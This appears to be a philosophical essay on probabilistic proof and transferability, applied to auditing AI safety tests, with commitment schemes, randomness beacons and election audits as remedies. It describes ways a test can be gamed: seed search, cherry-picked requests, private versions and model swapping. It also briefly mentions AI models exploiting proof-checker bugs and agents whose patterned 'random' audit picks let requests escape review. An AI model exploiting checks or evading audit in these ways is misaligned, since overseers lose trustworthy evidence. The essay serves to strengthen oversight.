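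The distinction between knowledge and high probability also matters when someone combines several claims. Fallis notes that a conclusion drawn from many highly probable results may itself be improbable. If a safety argument needs 100 independent claims to be true and each is 99% likely, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%. A regulator who treated each claim as known, as a mathematician treats theorems, would accept a conclusion that is probably false.

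## Deciding whether the tester's warrant reaches people who did not run the test

A tester who sampled the requests herself and watched a model refuse them has direct evidence about that model. A hospital, regulator or newspaper reader has only her report. Whether her report can pass her warrant on to them is a separate question from whether she has knowledge, and Hamami sets the question about third parties aside for that reason. Easwaran also separates the two, allowing that a proof may give its author knowledge even if its content alone cannot convince a reader.

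### Proofs that convince by their content

Easwaran argues that someone who refused to trust road signs, or friends who promised to meet her for dinner, would find life very difficult. A mathematician can be more suspicious within her own specialty, because a deductive proof can convince her even if she distrusts its author. She only has to accept the premises and see that each step follows.

Easwaran calls a proof transferable if a competent reader can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering what the proof contains, without relying on how the author arrived at its statements.

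Rabin's test does not meet this standard. Suppose an author claims that 91 is prime and publishes the ten numbers he tried: 9, 10, 12, 16, 17, 22, 29, 38, 53 and 62. A reader can confirm by arithmetic that none of them is a witness. But 91 is 7 × 13, and the author picked ten of the 18 candidates that are not witnesses. Ten random draws would miss every witness about once in ten million attempts. The reader cannot tell from the numbers whether the author picked them or drew them at random, because a random draw is as likely to produce this sequence as any other.

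Easwaran's example is a list of 100 non-witnesses for a large number. Even if the number is composite, up to a quarter of the candidates can be non-witnesses, so a dishonest author might need only about 400 tries to collect 100 of them.

The same list can therefore justify very different credences. Suppose the number has 1,024 binary digits, and the author and a reader both start at 354 to 1 against its being prime. The author drew the 100 candidates himself, so his odds in favour rise by a factor of at least 4^100. The reader thinks an author with a composite number would cherry-pick the list 5% of the time, so her odds rise by a factor of at most 20, to about 18 to 1 against at best. A longer list would not help her, because cherry-picking is part of the error floor, which does not fall as the list grows.

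One possible remedy is for everyone to use the same public list of candidates. Easwaran considers taking them from the digits of π or from a published table of distances between stars. This stops the author from choosing a list that suits his number, but he may still be able to find a composite number that passes with the public list. If the list contained only 2, he could offer 2,047. Since 2^11 = 2,048 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2,047, so does its power 2^1,023, and 2,047 passes even though it is 23 × 89. A longer list makes cheating harder but does not rule it out. For example, 3,215,031,751 is composite and passes with 2, 3, 5 and 7.

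Easwaran accepts that a long enough public list may work if the author needs one particular number to be prime. The list fails if any prime from some set will do and the author does not explain how he picked his. Easwaran concludes that authors have to draw fresh candidates each time, perhaps from the nanoseconds between their keystrokes, and that readers have to trust that they did.

An AI developer can choose test requests that suit the model or train the model to suit the test. A model that complies with a tenth of a pool of 200,000 weapons requests still refuses 180,000 of them, and the developer could publish 1,000 of those. If the test is a public benchmark, the developer can instead train the model until it refuses every prompt on it. Committing to the model before anyone draws the requests can prevent the developer from training it to suit them. It can also prevent the developer from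 choosing favorable requests, if the developer does not control the draw.

Another of Easwaran's examples is closer to a test of a closed model, whose developer keeps its internal parameters private. An experimenter wants to show that no route through a network visits every point exactly once. She makes DNA strands that represent the points and links, mixes them so that they join, and removes every strand that does not represent such a route. If no strands remain, there is very probably no such route. A reader of the primality paper can at least recompute whether 10 is a witness, but a reader of the DNA paper has to take even the result on trust, as does a reader who wants to know whether a closed model refused request number 614.

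### Why mathematicians distrust the author

In *Deductive proofs* (2012), a post on the blog M-Phi about Easwaran's paper, the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes traces the demand for transferable proofs to ancient Greek debates, in which one speaker tried to establish a conclusion and an opponent tried to block it. When mathematicians began to write proofs down, they built the opponent's role into the method, so each step now has to withstand any counterexample. Because an opponent has no reason to trust the speaker, a proof cannot depend on the author's word. A reader of a probabilistic proof, however, has to trust that the author did not cherry-pick the numbers.

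Her example of this scrutiny is from 2011, when Edward Nelson announced a proof that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict each other. Other mathematicians examined it at once, Terence Tao found the flaw, and Nelson withdrew the claim.

Easwaran replied to the M-Phi post that mathematicians learn a great deal by taking one another's word. Transferability only ensures that no accepted result has to depend on such testimony. A topologist may rely on a theorem from algebra without checking the proof, but a specialist in algebra can check it.

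Dutilh Novaes' account explains why mathematicians distrust a published list of random numbers, but it does not count against random tests in general. If the opponent is in the room, she can draw the numbers herself. The author then cannot prepare for them, so she does not need to trust him. Someone who later reads about their exchange does need to trust them, because the two could have agreed on the numbers beforehand. An auditor who draws her own requests is in the opponent's position, and the public is in the later reader's.

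### Jackson's defence of random tests

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, argues that Easwaran's definition cannot separate probabilistic proofs from the proofs that mathematicians accept. Read strictly, the definition requires that a reader be able to recover exactly the author's argument and be convinced by it. But mathematicians accept proof sketches, which leave out steps that different readers fill in differently. Even for a statement as simple as "3/10 < 4/13", one reader might cross-multiply and another might compare decimals.

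A looser reading would require only that competent readers can become convinced by considering what the author wrote. Jackson objects that this reading would not let them run random trials of their own. The reading therefore assumes that deduction deserves a privileged position, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Jackson thinks the random numbers an author drew are not part of the mathematics. If a paper mentions that its author first proved a lemma in a different way, nobody expects a proof of that remark, because it is about the author's past. The same applies to a list of random draws. Jackson's example is the claim that 2^6,972,593 − 1, a number with about two million digits, is prime. A paper can give readers that claim and tell them to run Rabin's test for as many rounds as they find convincing. More doubtful readers can run more rounds, and no reader has to rely on authority.

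Easwaran had already considered this defence. He agrees that readers can rerun the test and calls this property reproducibility, which scientific experiments usually have too. But a reader who reruns Rabin's test draws different numbers and so goes through different steps, whereas a reader of a deductive proof follows the author's steps. He adds that the rerun gives the reader new evidence, which is different from receiving the author's argument.

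Jackson is right that requiring identical steps is too strict. Easwaran himself accepts proof sketches, and he admits that the same program may carry out different calculations on different computers.

Easwaran's point about new evidence is stronger. Most readers could not have proved the theorem without the author's sketch, but a reader who runs fifty rounds of Rabin's test herself would be just as confident if the author had never run it. Her warrant comes from her own draws, although the author's paper told her which number to test and how. If she can easily rerun the test, it makes little difference whether we call this transfer, but if she can't, the paper's instructions give her no warrant.

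### Repetition and repair

In his 2011 reply to Easwaran, Fallis agrees that an account of mathematical methods has to consider the goals of the whole community, which his earlier papers had left out. According to *Collective Epistemology*, Schmitt's review of the book containing the reply, Fallis concedes that probabilistic proofs are not transferable but points out that people can repeat them, which reduces the risk of error. He therefore denies that the community's goals justify rejecting such proofs altogether.

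His argument is persuasive for Rabin's test. If ten readers each run ten rounds, a composite number passes all of them with probability at most 1/4^100. If one reader finds a witness, she can publish it and settle the matter for everyone. The community can then correct its mistakes without relying on any one member's word. Easwaran does not strongly disagree, since he thinks transferability only slightly improves a body of knowledge. He leaves mathematicians to debate whether to allow non-transferable proofs that are easy to replicate.

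Schmitt defends the traditional preference for deductive proof on other grounds. A probabilistic proof can be wrong even when nobody makes a mistake, while a deductive proof can be wrong only if somebody does. He suggests that mathematicians value this difference for its own sake. A third party has less reason to value it. Rabin's theorem limits the method's own risk of error, but no theorem limits the risk that someone cherry-picked the numbers, which is usually her larger worry.

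Mathematicians accept proofs that contain real mistakes, which is another difficulty for Easwaran. D'Alessandro, in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs* (2023), discusses Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional spaces. Several teams found gaps and incorrect statements in the proof and repaired them with Perelman's own methods, and mathematicians still credit him with the result. A reader may need creativity to make such repairs, so the written proof does not contain everything she needs.

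D'Alessandro concludes that an acceptable proof only has to be "corrigible", meaning correct in outline and repairable by the relevant experts. He thinks mathematicians already use this standard and are right to. Leading journals already take more than a year and a half to accept a typical paper, and stricter checking would slow them further. Important proofs also get more scrutiny over time, and errors in minor ones do little damage.

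He therefore splits transferability into two properties. A proof is "evaluable" if a competent reader could in principle check every step, and "impeccable" if it contains everything a typical expert needs to recognise it as correct. An acceptable proof must be evaluable but need not be impeccable. Probabilistic proofs are not evaluable, because no reader can check that the author drew the numbers at random.

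This distinction answers much of Jackson's complaint about proof sketches. A sketch may leave work for the reader, but she can judge each step she reconstructs. The distinction also separates faults in a safety report that a reader can correct from those she cannot. Suppose the developer publishes all 1,000 requests and responses, and a specialist finds four harmful responses that the graders missed. She can correct the count and recalculate the bound on the failure rate. But however expert she is, she cannot correct for a biased draw if the report contains no evidence of how the developer drew the requests.

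### Who can rerun a test of an AI model

Jackson's defence depends on readers who can run the test themselves. They can run Rabin's test with just the number and a computer, but to test an AI model they need access to the model.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. An outsider with enough computing power can then run the model herself. If she repeats the developer's requests under the same settings, she can detect falsely reported refusals. But this won't reveal whether the developer cherry-picked requests that the model refuses, because the model will normally refuse them again. To check for that, she has to draw new requests from the pool.

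A small rerun is enough to expose a gross deception. Fifty random draws from the pool have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one failure if the model complies with 10% of the requests, but only about a 40% chance if it complies with 1%. Even at 1%, if 20 outsiders each draw 50 requests independently, the chance that at least one of them finds a failure is over 99.99%. Readers who don't rerun the test can benefit too, provided that others do and publish any failures they find.

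To reproduce the whole test, the outsider needs the published weights, the pool, the scoring guide, and the system prompt and filters that the developer used. If the developer keeps the pool secret, the outsider can assemble another, but she is then testing a different claim. Readers of a primality paper don't have this problem, because everyone already has the numbers from 1 to n − 1. A rerun also covers only the copy she tested, since someone else may have retrained another copy to comply with weapons requests.

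With a closed model, an outsider can at best send requests through the company's service. The company could give her a different version from the one in its report, recognise her account, or block it for asking about weapons. She usually has to take the company's word that it has done none of these things.

Scientists also publish results that others cannot reproduce. Easwaran mentions measurements that destroy a unique meteorite, experiments that need the Large Hadron Collider, and medical trials that would be unethical to repeat once one treatment has proved much better. He has also heard that some laboratories leave details out of their papers to keep rivals from overtaking them. Tests of closed models are often both expensive and secret. Safety is another reason for secrecy, because publishing a pool of weapons requests might help people build weapons.

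Jackson's defence therefore works best where outsiders depend least on the developer's report. A hospital that can download a model can test it before relying on it, but one considering a closed model needs the developer's evidence much more and is much less able to reproduce it. Jackson could dismiss the author's draws as mere history because his readers could make their own. Readers who cannot must rely on the author's draws as evidence, so they need some reason to believe the account of them.

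### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can now accept proofs from an author they do not trust at all, including an AI. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that its models produced. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a project that teaches mathematicians to use the proof language Lean, counts 290 theorems in these papers that came with Lean code.

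In Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. Freer and Subramanian's *Lean* (2026) explains that a small trusted program called the kernel then checks the proof, which can come from an untrusted source. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents this as a solution to a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result.

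Cherry-picking does no harm when checking a proof. If the proof passes the checks, the theorem is true, even if an AI discarded a million failed attempts before finding the proof. But a developer who discarded a million samples of requests before finding one in which the model refused every request would have no evidence that the model is safe.

A reader still has work to do, and Xena advises her to start by comparing the formal statement with the claim in the paper. Its example is a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. The faulty version lets a, b and c be any of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For about 38 of OpenAI's 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not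 claimed that it did. For instance, the code for a paper on a conjecture from 1960 proves only one of the paper's intermediate results.

Some statements are hard to read because they depend on so many definitions. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with a 10,000-page proof. The definitions behind its statement fill about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the relevant definitions.

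The reader also has to compile the code. Anyone may recheck a formalised proof this way, but it can take powerful equipment that not everyone has. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, the Xena post's author ran out of memory trying to compile it. He declined to vouch for the work until he had seen it compile, which it did after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

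The Lean reference manual tells readers to treat AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as possibly malicious, and recommends checking them with a stricter tool. It also warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one.

The checker may also have faults. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some users worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though he had not seen one do so unasked. Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner's own comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement, and mathematicians used it to recheck Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

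In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is still basically an appeal to authority. He believes such theorems, but says he does not know they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

Friedman is right about a reader who has only heard that a proof passed. A reader who compiles the code and understands the statement depends on the people who wrote the checker instead of the theorem's author, and she can reduce that dependence by running several independent checkers. Friedman's standard for knowledge is also so demanding that, by it, nobody knows the classification of finite simple groups, because no single person has followed the whole proof.

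Lean could check the calculation that turns 1,000 refusals into a 0.3% bound, but the calculation assumes that someone drew the requests at random and that the model refused them. No proof checker can confirm either assumption, because both are claims about past events.

### Three ways for warrant to reach an outsider

An outsider can inspect the record of the test, rerun the test, or rely on someone's word.

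| Route | What she needs | What she must do | What she still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the record | The requests, responses and scores, with evidence of who drew the requests and how | Check the scoring and the link between the draw and the requests | That the record is genuine and complete, unless it includes proof of this |
| Rerunning the test | The same system, the pool, the scoring guide and enough computing power | Draw new requests and score the responses | That users will get the system she tested |
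| Relying on someone's word | A source with access to the evidence, and reasons to think the source competent and honest | Judge the source, including its interests and past reports | The draw, the scoring and the report |

An outsider can check a mathematical proof by reading it, because the proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion. The record of a random test must also show that the requests came from a draw the developer could not control. An outsider may need specialist knowledge to judge the responses, and the developer may refuse to publish those that contain dangerous information.

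People who rerun the test don't have to trust the original tester's sampling or scoring, but rerunning it requires the most access. It may also require the most skill, since an outsider who scores responses badly can pass an unsafe model.

Relying on someone's word requires the least access. According to Easwaran, the philosopher David Corfield asks why an outsider should care how a trustworthy expert became confident of a result. Easwaran agrees that someone who cannot judge the methods must rely on the expert's confidence. But a fellow specialist can also judge the expert, and may find her reliable about some things and not others. A friend of Easwaran's described the logician Boris Zilber as "everywhere locally wrong but globally right", because his conjectures proved false but led to good theorems. An evaluator may likewise be good at finding jailbreaks but poor at estimating failure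 rates, so an outsider needs reasons to trust the evaluator on the particular claim.

The hospital can combine all three checks by inspecting how the developer drew the weapons requests, running its own clinical questions through the company's service, and asking an auditor to confirm that the service uses the version in the report. If the auditor is wrong about the version, the first two checks may concern a model that the hospital's staff will never use.

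## Keeping the random choices out of interested hands

Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a random test, and its developer secretly runs the test 20 times with new requests each time. The chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the developer publishes only a passing run, readers cannot tell that there were others. A pass picked from 20 secret attempts multiplies the odds that the model is safe by at most 1.6, while a pass on a test run only once could multiply them by 20.

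A stricter test offers limited protection against a developer that has the pool and can choose the random seed, the starting number from which a program derives the whole sample. In the running example, a model that complies with 1% of the pool gets through 1,000 random requests only about once in 23,000 draws, and no developer would run the whole test that often. But the developer can put all 200,000 requests to the model once, note the 2,000 or so that it complies with, and then try seeds until one produces a sample that avoids them all. That takes about 23,000 seeds on average, which a laptop can try in under a minute. Anyone who later enters the published seed will get the same 1,000 requests and see 1,000 refusals.

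### Choosing the version and learning the questions

A developer can also test several versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test versions privately and withhold the scores, and Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

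To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above their true level. Meta's versions presumably differed, so picking the best may also have selected a better model, but its score would still have been too high. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the site, and they disclose this.

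Developers can gain even more by knowing what kind of questions to expect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test set resembling the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

### Committing before the draw

All of these tricks require the developer to choose something after learning what the test will contain or how it came out. Commitments prevent this by fixing the choices first. A program such as SHA-256 turns any file into a short digital fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows how to make two files with the same fingerprint. If outsiders might guess the file's contents, the publisher adds secret random characters to it before fingerprinting it, so that outsiders cannot confirm a guess.

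For the developer's weapons test, the steps would be:

1. The developer publishes fingerprints of the model, its system prompt and its filters. The auditor publishes fingerprints of the pool and the scoring guide, and announces the number of requests, the pass mark, and the source and time of a future random value.
2. At that time, a source that neither of them controls produces the value.
3. A public rule turns the value into a seed and the seed into a list of request numbers.
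4. The auditor runs those requests and publishes the result, whatever it is. An abandoned run counts as a failure.

The scoring guide belongs in the first step because a developer who could redefine "usable help" after reading the answers might turn a fail into a pass. For step 3, the US standards agency NIST describes joining the published statement S to the random value R and using the fingerprint of the result, Hash(S‖R), as the seed. Two tests that use the same random value then get different samples. To pick the first request, a program can fingerprint the seed together with the number 1, read the result as a large number, and take the remainder after dividing by 200,000. It uses 2 for the second request, and so on.

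The fingerprint must be fixed before the random value is known. Otherwise, the developer could keep adding spaces to the system prompt, changing the fingerprint and therefore the sample each time, until the sample favored the model.

Step 4 deals with repeated tests, because a reader who sees 19 failures alongside one pass can tell that the pass is weak evidence. Singh and colleagues likewise recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score and limit how many private versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

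With these steps in place, choosing among versions does much less harm. A developer may privately test 27 versions and submit the best, but the official sample is new, so luck in the private tests does not carry over to the official score. If the developer has trained a version on the pool itself, though, that version will do better on the pool than in use.

### Where the random value comes from

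Dice rolled in public are a good source of randomness if the witnesses are independent of both parties. People who cannot attend can rely instead on a randomness beacon, which publishes a new random value on a fixed schedule. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes an audit protocol called NoCherry that uses drand, a beacon that produces a value every three seconds. Several organisations run drand together. Each holds part of a secret key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to produce each value. Each round has only one valid value, so the organisations cannot generate several and pick one. Anyone can check the value's signature afterwards.

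Users still have to trust that fewer than the minimum number collude, because a group of that size could compute future values in advance. They also need evidence that the commitment came before the value. In NoCherry, several independent servers record when they received the commitment, and the value published two rounds after the one current at signing selects the sample. A dishonest server could backdate a commitment, so the person relying on the audit names the servers in advance and demands a receipt from each. One honest server is then enough to prevent backdating.

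Parties who distrust every outside source can generate the seed together. Suppose the developer, the auditor and a patients' group each choose a 20-digit number, and the seed is the last 20 digits of the sum. If at least one of them chooses at random and keeps the number secret, the seed is random whatever the others choose. But if they announce their numbers in turn, the last party can pick a number that produces any seed it wants. They can prevent this by publishing commitments to their numbers before anyone reveals one. The developer might then refuse to reveal its number if it dislikes the emerging total, so the rules should treat a refusal as a failed test.

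Asking an AI system to choose at random does not work well. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), researchers told four models to send about 1% of customer requests for human review, selected at random. The models selected none in 384 answers when the requests had no identifiers, and 78 in 2,304 answers when they did. Every selection fitted a simple rule, such as a request number divisible by 100, so someone who controlled the numbering could keep a request out of the audit.

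### Whether this answers the objection to fixed lists

Easwaran objected to fixed public lists of candidates for Rabin's test because an author can search for a composite number that passes the test with every candidate on the list. The author can do this only if the list exists before he chooses the number. If the author publishes the number on Monday and a beacon value determines the candidates on Tuesday, he cannot choose either to suit the other.

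He could still publish a million composite numbers and later mention only one that passed ten rounds by luck. In arithmetic, running more rounds easily solves this. With fifty rounds, the chance that any of the million passes is below 1 in 10^24.

A signed beacon value also lets readers check that the stated process produced the numbers, which they cannot do when an author draws his own. They still depend on the author having published his number before the value appeared, and on nobody having known the value early. The proof is therefore still not transferable in Easwaran's sense, because a reader cannot establish these facts by considering its content. But she no longer has to take the author's word for them, and if she saved his announcement on Monday, she can confirm the first herself. This largely answers Easwaran's practical worry about cherry-picking.

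### Risk-limiting election audits

Election officials already use this procedure in public. In a risk-limiting audit, they check randomly chosen paper ballots by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, and count every ballot if they never get it. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit stops before a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong, whatever the cause. The risk limit is the audit's soundness error. With a limit of 10%, an audit of a wrong outcome leads to a full count at least 90% of the time.

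Like other error bounds, the risk limit is not the chance that the final outcome is wrong, though Lindeman and Stark note that people sometimes read it that way. The audit won't overturn a correct outcome, because officials change the result only after a full hand count.

The most efficient kind is a comparison audit, in which officials compare each sampled ballot with the machine's record of that ballot. The sample size depends on the diluted margin m, which is the winner's lead in votes divided by the number of ballots cast. If the reported winner really lost, errors must account for the whole lead. One misread ballot can change the lead by at most two votes, so the machines must have misread at least m/2 of the ballots. A false outcome therefore guarantees a minimum density of witnesses, as in Rabin's theorem. The chance that n random ballots reveal no error is at most

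(1 − m/2)^n

This falls to 10% when n is about 4.6/m. Lindeman and Stark's rule requires slightly more, 4.8/m, because it includes an allowance that keeps the sample from growing too quickly when errors appear.

In their example, 10,000 people vote and the winner leads by 4,000 to 3,500, so the margin m is 5%. Officials can stop after 96 ballots if they find no discrepancy. If one ballot shows that the machine overstated the lead by one vote, they need 124, and if it overstated the lead by two, they need 236. With ten million voters and the same percentage margin, 96 error-free ballots would still be enough. A margin of 0.2% would require 2,400.

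Other audit designs can need far more ballot cards. According to Stark (2023), Georgia's 2022 audit tabulated more than 231,000, while his newer method would have needed about 1,300.

All of this depends on a trustworthy paper trail. Voters must have been able to check the paper, so officials cannot audit paperless touchscreen machines this way. Officials also need convincing evidence that nobody altered, added or lost ballots. Lindeman and Stark write that without such evidence the audit "might be mere theater".

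Colorado follows the same order of commitment and draw. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) sets this timetable:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 32 days before the election | The state publishes the risk limit, at most 5% for statewide contests and 10% for countywide ones in comparison audits |
| Tenth day after the election | Counties upload their lists of stored ballots and the machines' records, with fingerprints of both |
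| Thirteenth day | At a public meeting, people roll a ten-sided die to produce a seed of at least 20 digits, and a public program turns the seed into a list of ballots |
| After the draw | Boards nominated by the main parties check the ballots, and the state posts the comparison |

Colorado picks members of the public at random to roll the dice for its post-election audit, and staff roll only if nobody attends. *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (Colorado Department of State, 2025) reports that officials used 20 dice to produce a 20-digit seed in November 2025. The department also says that the audit has taken place in every election since 2017 and has never revealed a discrepancy caused by a voting system malfunction. That is the state's own account, but anyone with the seed and the lists can check that officials examined the right ballots.

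### Whether audits raise public confidence

A well-run audit gives voters a reason for confidence, but they may not feel more confident. MIT Election Lab (2023) noted that very little research had tested the claim that audits raise confidence. In *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits*, Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann (2021) found that 105 US participants felt less confident when told how few ballots such an audit checks. Their reaction is understandable but mistaken, since the strength of the evidence depends on the number of ballots checked and the margin, and hardly at all on the percentage checked.

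In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,000 Americans about hypothetical elections. Merely mentioning an audit did not raise confidence. When respondents compared audits with different features, publishing the results had the largest positive effect. Respondents also preferred audits by an outside contractor and audits that covered 10% of ballots rather than 1%. The number of discrepancies found (0, 10 or 100) had no consistent effect.

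Later surveys are more encouraging. The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence initial findings* describes an experiment with more than 6,000 Americans in late 2024. Illustrated summaries of a real audit raised confidence in that jurisdiction's elections but not in elections elsewhere. Summaries that explained the process step by step raised it most. In *Election Transparency*, Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026) also found, from a survey of Florida voters, that seeing audit results can raise confidence and that the format matters.

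Effects found in surveys may not occur outside them. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* reports on a field experiment during the 2024 election. A campaign aimed at conservative voters in Texas did not raise general confidence, although similar messages had worked in surveys. The campaign was not specifically about audits.

None of these studies shows whether the added confidence is warranted in the sense defined earlier, because none tested whether people would lose it if the audit were rigged. People did at least prefer public results and outside auditors, both of which make rigging harder.

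### Applying the procedure to a safety test

A safety auditor can save specialists' time by copying the comparison audit. Suppose the developer runs 10,000 randomly drawn requests, scores the responses and reports a failure rate of 0.5%, against a limit of 1%. It publishes a commitment to all the responses and scores before a beacon value selects which responses the auditor will score again. If the true rate among the 10,000 is at least 1%, the developer must have misreported at least 0.5% of the scores. About 600 random checks then have a 95% chance of finding a wrong score, so the auditor need not check the other 9,400.

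*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) analyses this division of labour in general. If g is the gap between the rate an honest developer may have and the rate the auditor must catch, the developer's work grows in proportion to 1/g², but the auditor's grows only in proportion to 1/g. At a gap of 1%, the developer does about a hundred times as much work as the auditor, ignoring constant factors.

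Honest disagreement between graders limits the saving. Couteau and colleagues' method requires the gap g to be more than twice the average disagreement. If g is half a percentage point, the developer's and auditor's specialists would have to disagree on fewer than one response in 400. They may well disagree more often than that about what counts as usable help with weapons.

The same idea can apply to training. *OVIG* (2026) proposes a way to check that a company trained a model as it claims. The company first commits to the final model and to evidence from stages of the training run. A beacon value or blockchain record that appears later determines which stages a committee repeats, so the company cannot know in advance which stages it could safely falsify.

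The developer could commit to one model and send the auditor's requests to another, and no random draw would reveal this. Outsiders therefore also need a record that ties the answers to the committed model, just as an election audit needs a paper trail. Even a fair draw does not make it easier to support a claim that a system never does something.

### Secret and public test items

Keeping a pool of test requests secret keeps it out of training data but also prevents outsiders from inspecting it. Karamuk and colleagues designed NoCherry as a compromise. The holder of a secret pool publishes a commitment to every item, and the beacon value then selects, say, 10% of them for the holder to reveal. Outsiders inspect those items and use them to judge the rest, which stay secret. This draw selects items for people to inspect, whereas the earlier one selected requests to send to the model.

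At a 10% sampling rate, the chance of selecting at least one bad item is over 99% if the pool contains 50 of them, but only 10% if it contains one. Repeated draws weaken this check too. If a pool of 1,000 items contains ten bad ones, a single draw misses them all with probability 0.35. If the holder can secretly draw five times, the probability that at least one draw misses them all rises to 0.88.

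NoCherry therefore gives each audit a name agreed in advance, and an honest server accepts only one commitment under each name. A holder who dislikes a draw might still abandon it, blame a faulty server and try again under a new name. The excuse would be plausible, because even with the better of two timing methods, 14 of 140 trial commitments did not reach all three servers in time. The person relying on the audit must ask the servers what they registered and treat an incomplete audit as a failure, even though an honest holder will then fail when a server was at fault.

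The protocol gives evidence about the items in the pool but cannot show that the holder left nothing out. A holder who can register under many identities can also make many attempts, so someone has to check who is registering. Karamuk and colleagues have published working software, but they have tested its timing only with servers on a local network. They plan to use it in a video benchmark connected with PeerBench, a proposal for community-run AI evaluation, where each invited institution would have a single identity.

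Revealing items also uses up the pool. If each audit reveals 10% of the items that are still secret, fewer than half remain secret after seven audits, unless the holder adds new ones. Testing a closed model uses up items even if the auditor publishes nothing, because the requests pass through the developer's servers. After 20 tests of 1,000 requests each, the developer would have seen nearly 10% of the 200,000. An auditor can often publish those requests afterwards with little further loss of secrecy, and then stop using them. If the requests are about weapons, she may have to show the sample only to vetted specialists, so the public would again have to rely on someone's word.

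Couteau and colleagues consider another way to replace used items. The parties agree on a program that generates test requests, freeze the model, and then run the program with a public value such as a lottery result. Any number of auditors can use the resulting set to test that model, but a later model needs a new set because its developer may have trained it on the old one. New sets are easy to generate, but artificial requests may not resemble those people actually send.

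## Giving outsiders a record they can check

A fair draw determines which requests the auditor sends, but outsiders also need evidence that the committed model answered them. Tang notes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that nobody outside a laboratory can currently confirm that the system it tested is the one they use, or that its transcript is complete. Operating systems are easier to check because their makers usually publish builds that others can reproduce and compare by fingerprint. An AI developer can also publish a fingerprint of its model, but the fingerprint doesn't show which model produced a given answer.

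The developer can supply that link with a mathematical proof of the computation or a signature from secure hardware. The proofs were developed from a method for convincing one person at a time.

### A proof that convinces one person

Ana has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Ben is colour-blind and suspects that they are the same. She can convince him as follows:

1. Ben holds one ball in each hand and shows them to Ana.
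2. He puts both behind his back, tosses a coin, and swaps the balls if it lands heads.
3. He shows them again, and Ana says whether he swapped them.

If the balls differ in colour, Ana is right every time. If they are the same colour, she can only guess, so each round halves her chance of passing. After 20 rounds, that chance is below one in a million. Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. It works only if Ben keeps the coin toss hidden until Ana answers, since a mirror behind him would let her see the toss and pass even with two red balls.

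Ben learns that the balls differ but not which one is red. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined "learns nothing else" exactly, as Ilango explains in *Gödel in Cryptography* (2025). A proof is zero-knowledge if an efficient program, called a simulator, can produce both sides of any such conversation without the prover's help. Ben can simulate his session with Ana by tossing a coin 20 times, writing down "swapped" or "not swapped" after each toss, and entering the same words as Ana's answers. The result looks exactly like the record of a real session, so a real session gives him no information he could not have produced alone.

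For the same reason, the record gives no one else evidence. If Ben shows it to Carla, she can't tell whether Ana answered any questions. A video would not help much, because Ana and Ben could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. Ben's trust is warranted because he tossed the coin himself and hid the result, but Carla has only his word for that. To get the same warrant, she has to take his place and toss the coin herself.

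Such a record can't convince a reader by its content alone, so it isn't transferable in Easwaran's sense. A list of numbers from Rabin's test isn't transferable either, but it comes closer, because a reader can at least check the arithmetic.

Bledin's *Challenging epistemology* (2008) concludes that interactive zero-knowledge proofs are not mathematical proofs. He also argues that the lessons philosophers of mathematics might draw from them, for example about interaction or probabilistic evidence, are either old or misleading. The first conclusion is easy to accept if a mathematical proof has to convince readers who were not present. But whatever we call the procedure, it has still raised Ben's odds that the balls differ by a factor of a million. An auditor who questions a developer in this way can likewise end up with excellent evidence that she can't pass on to others.

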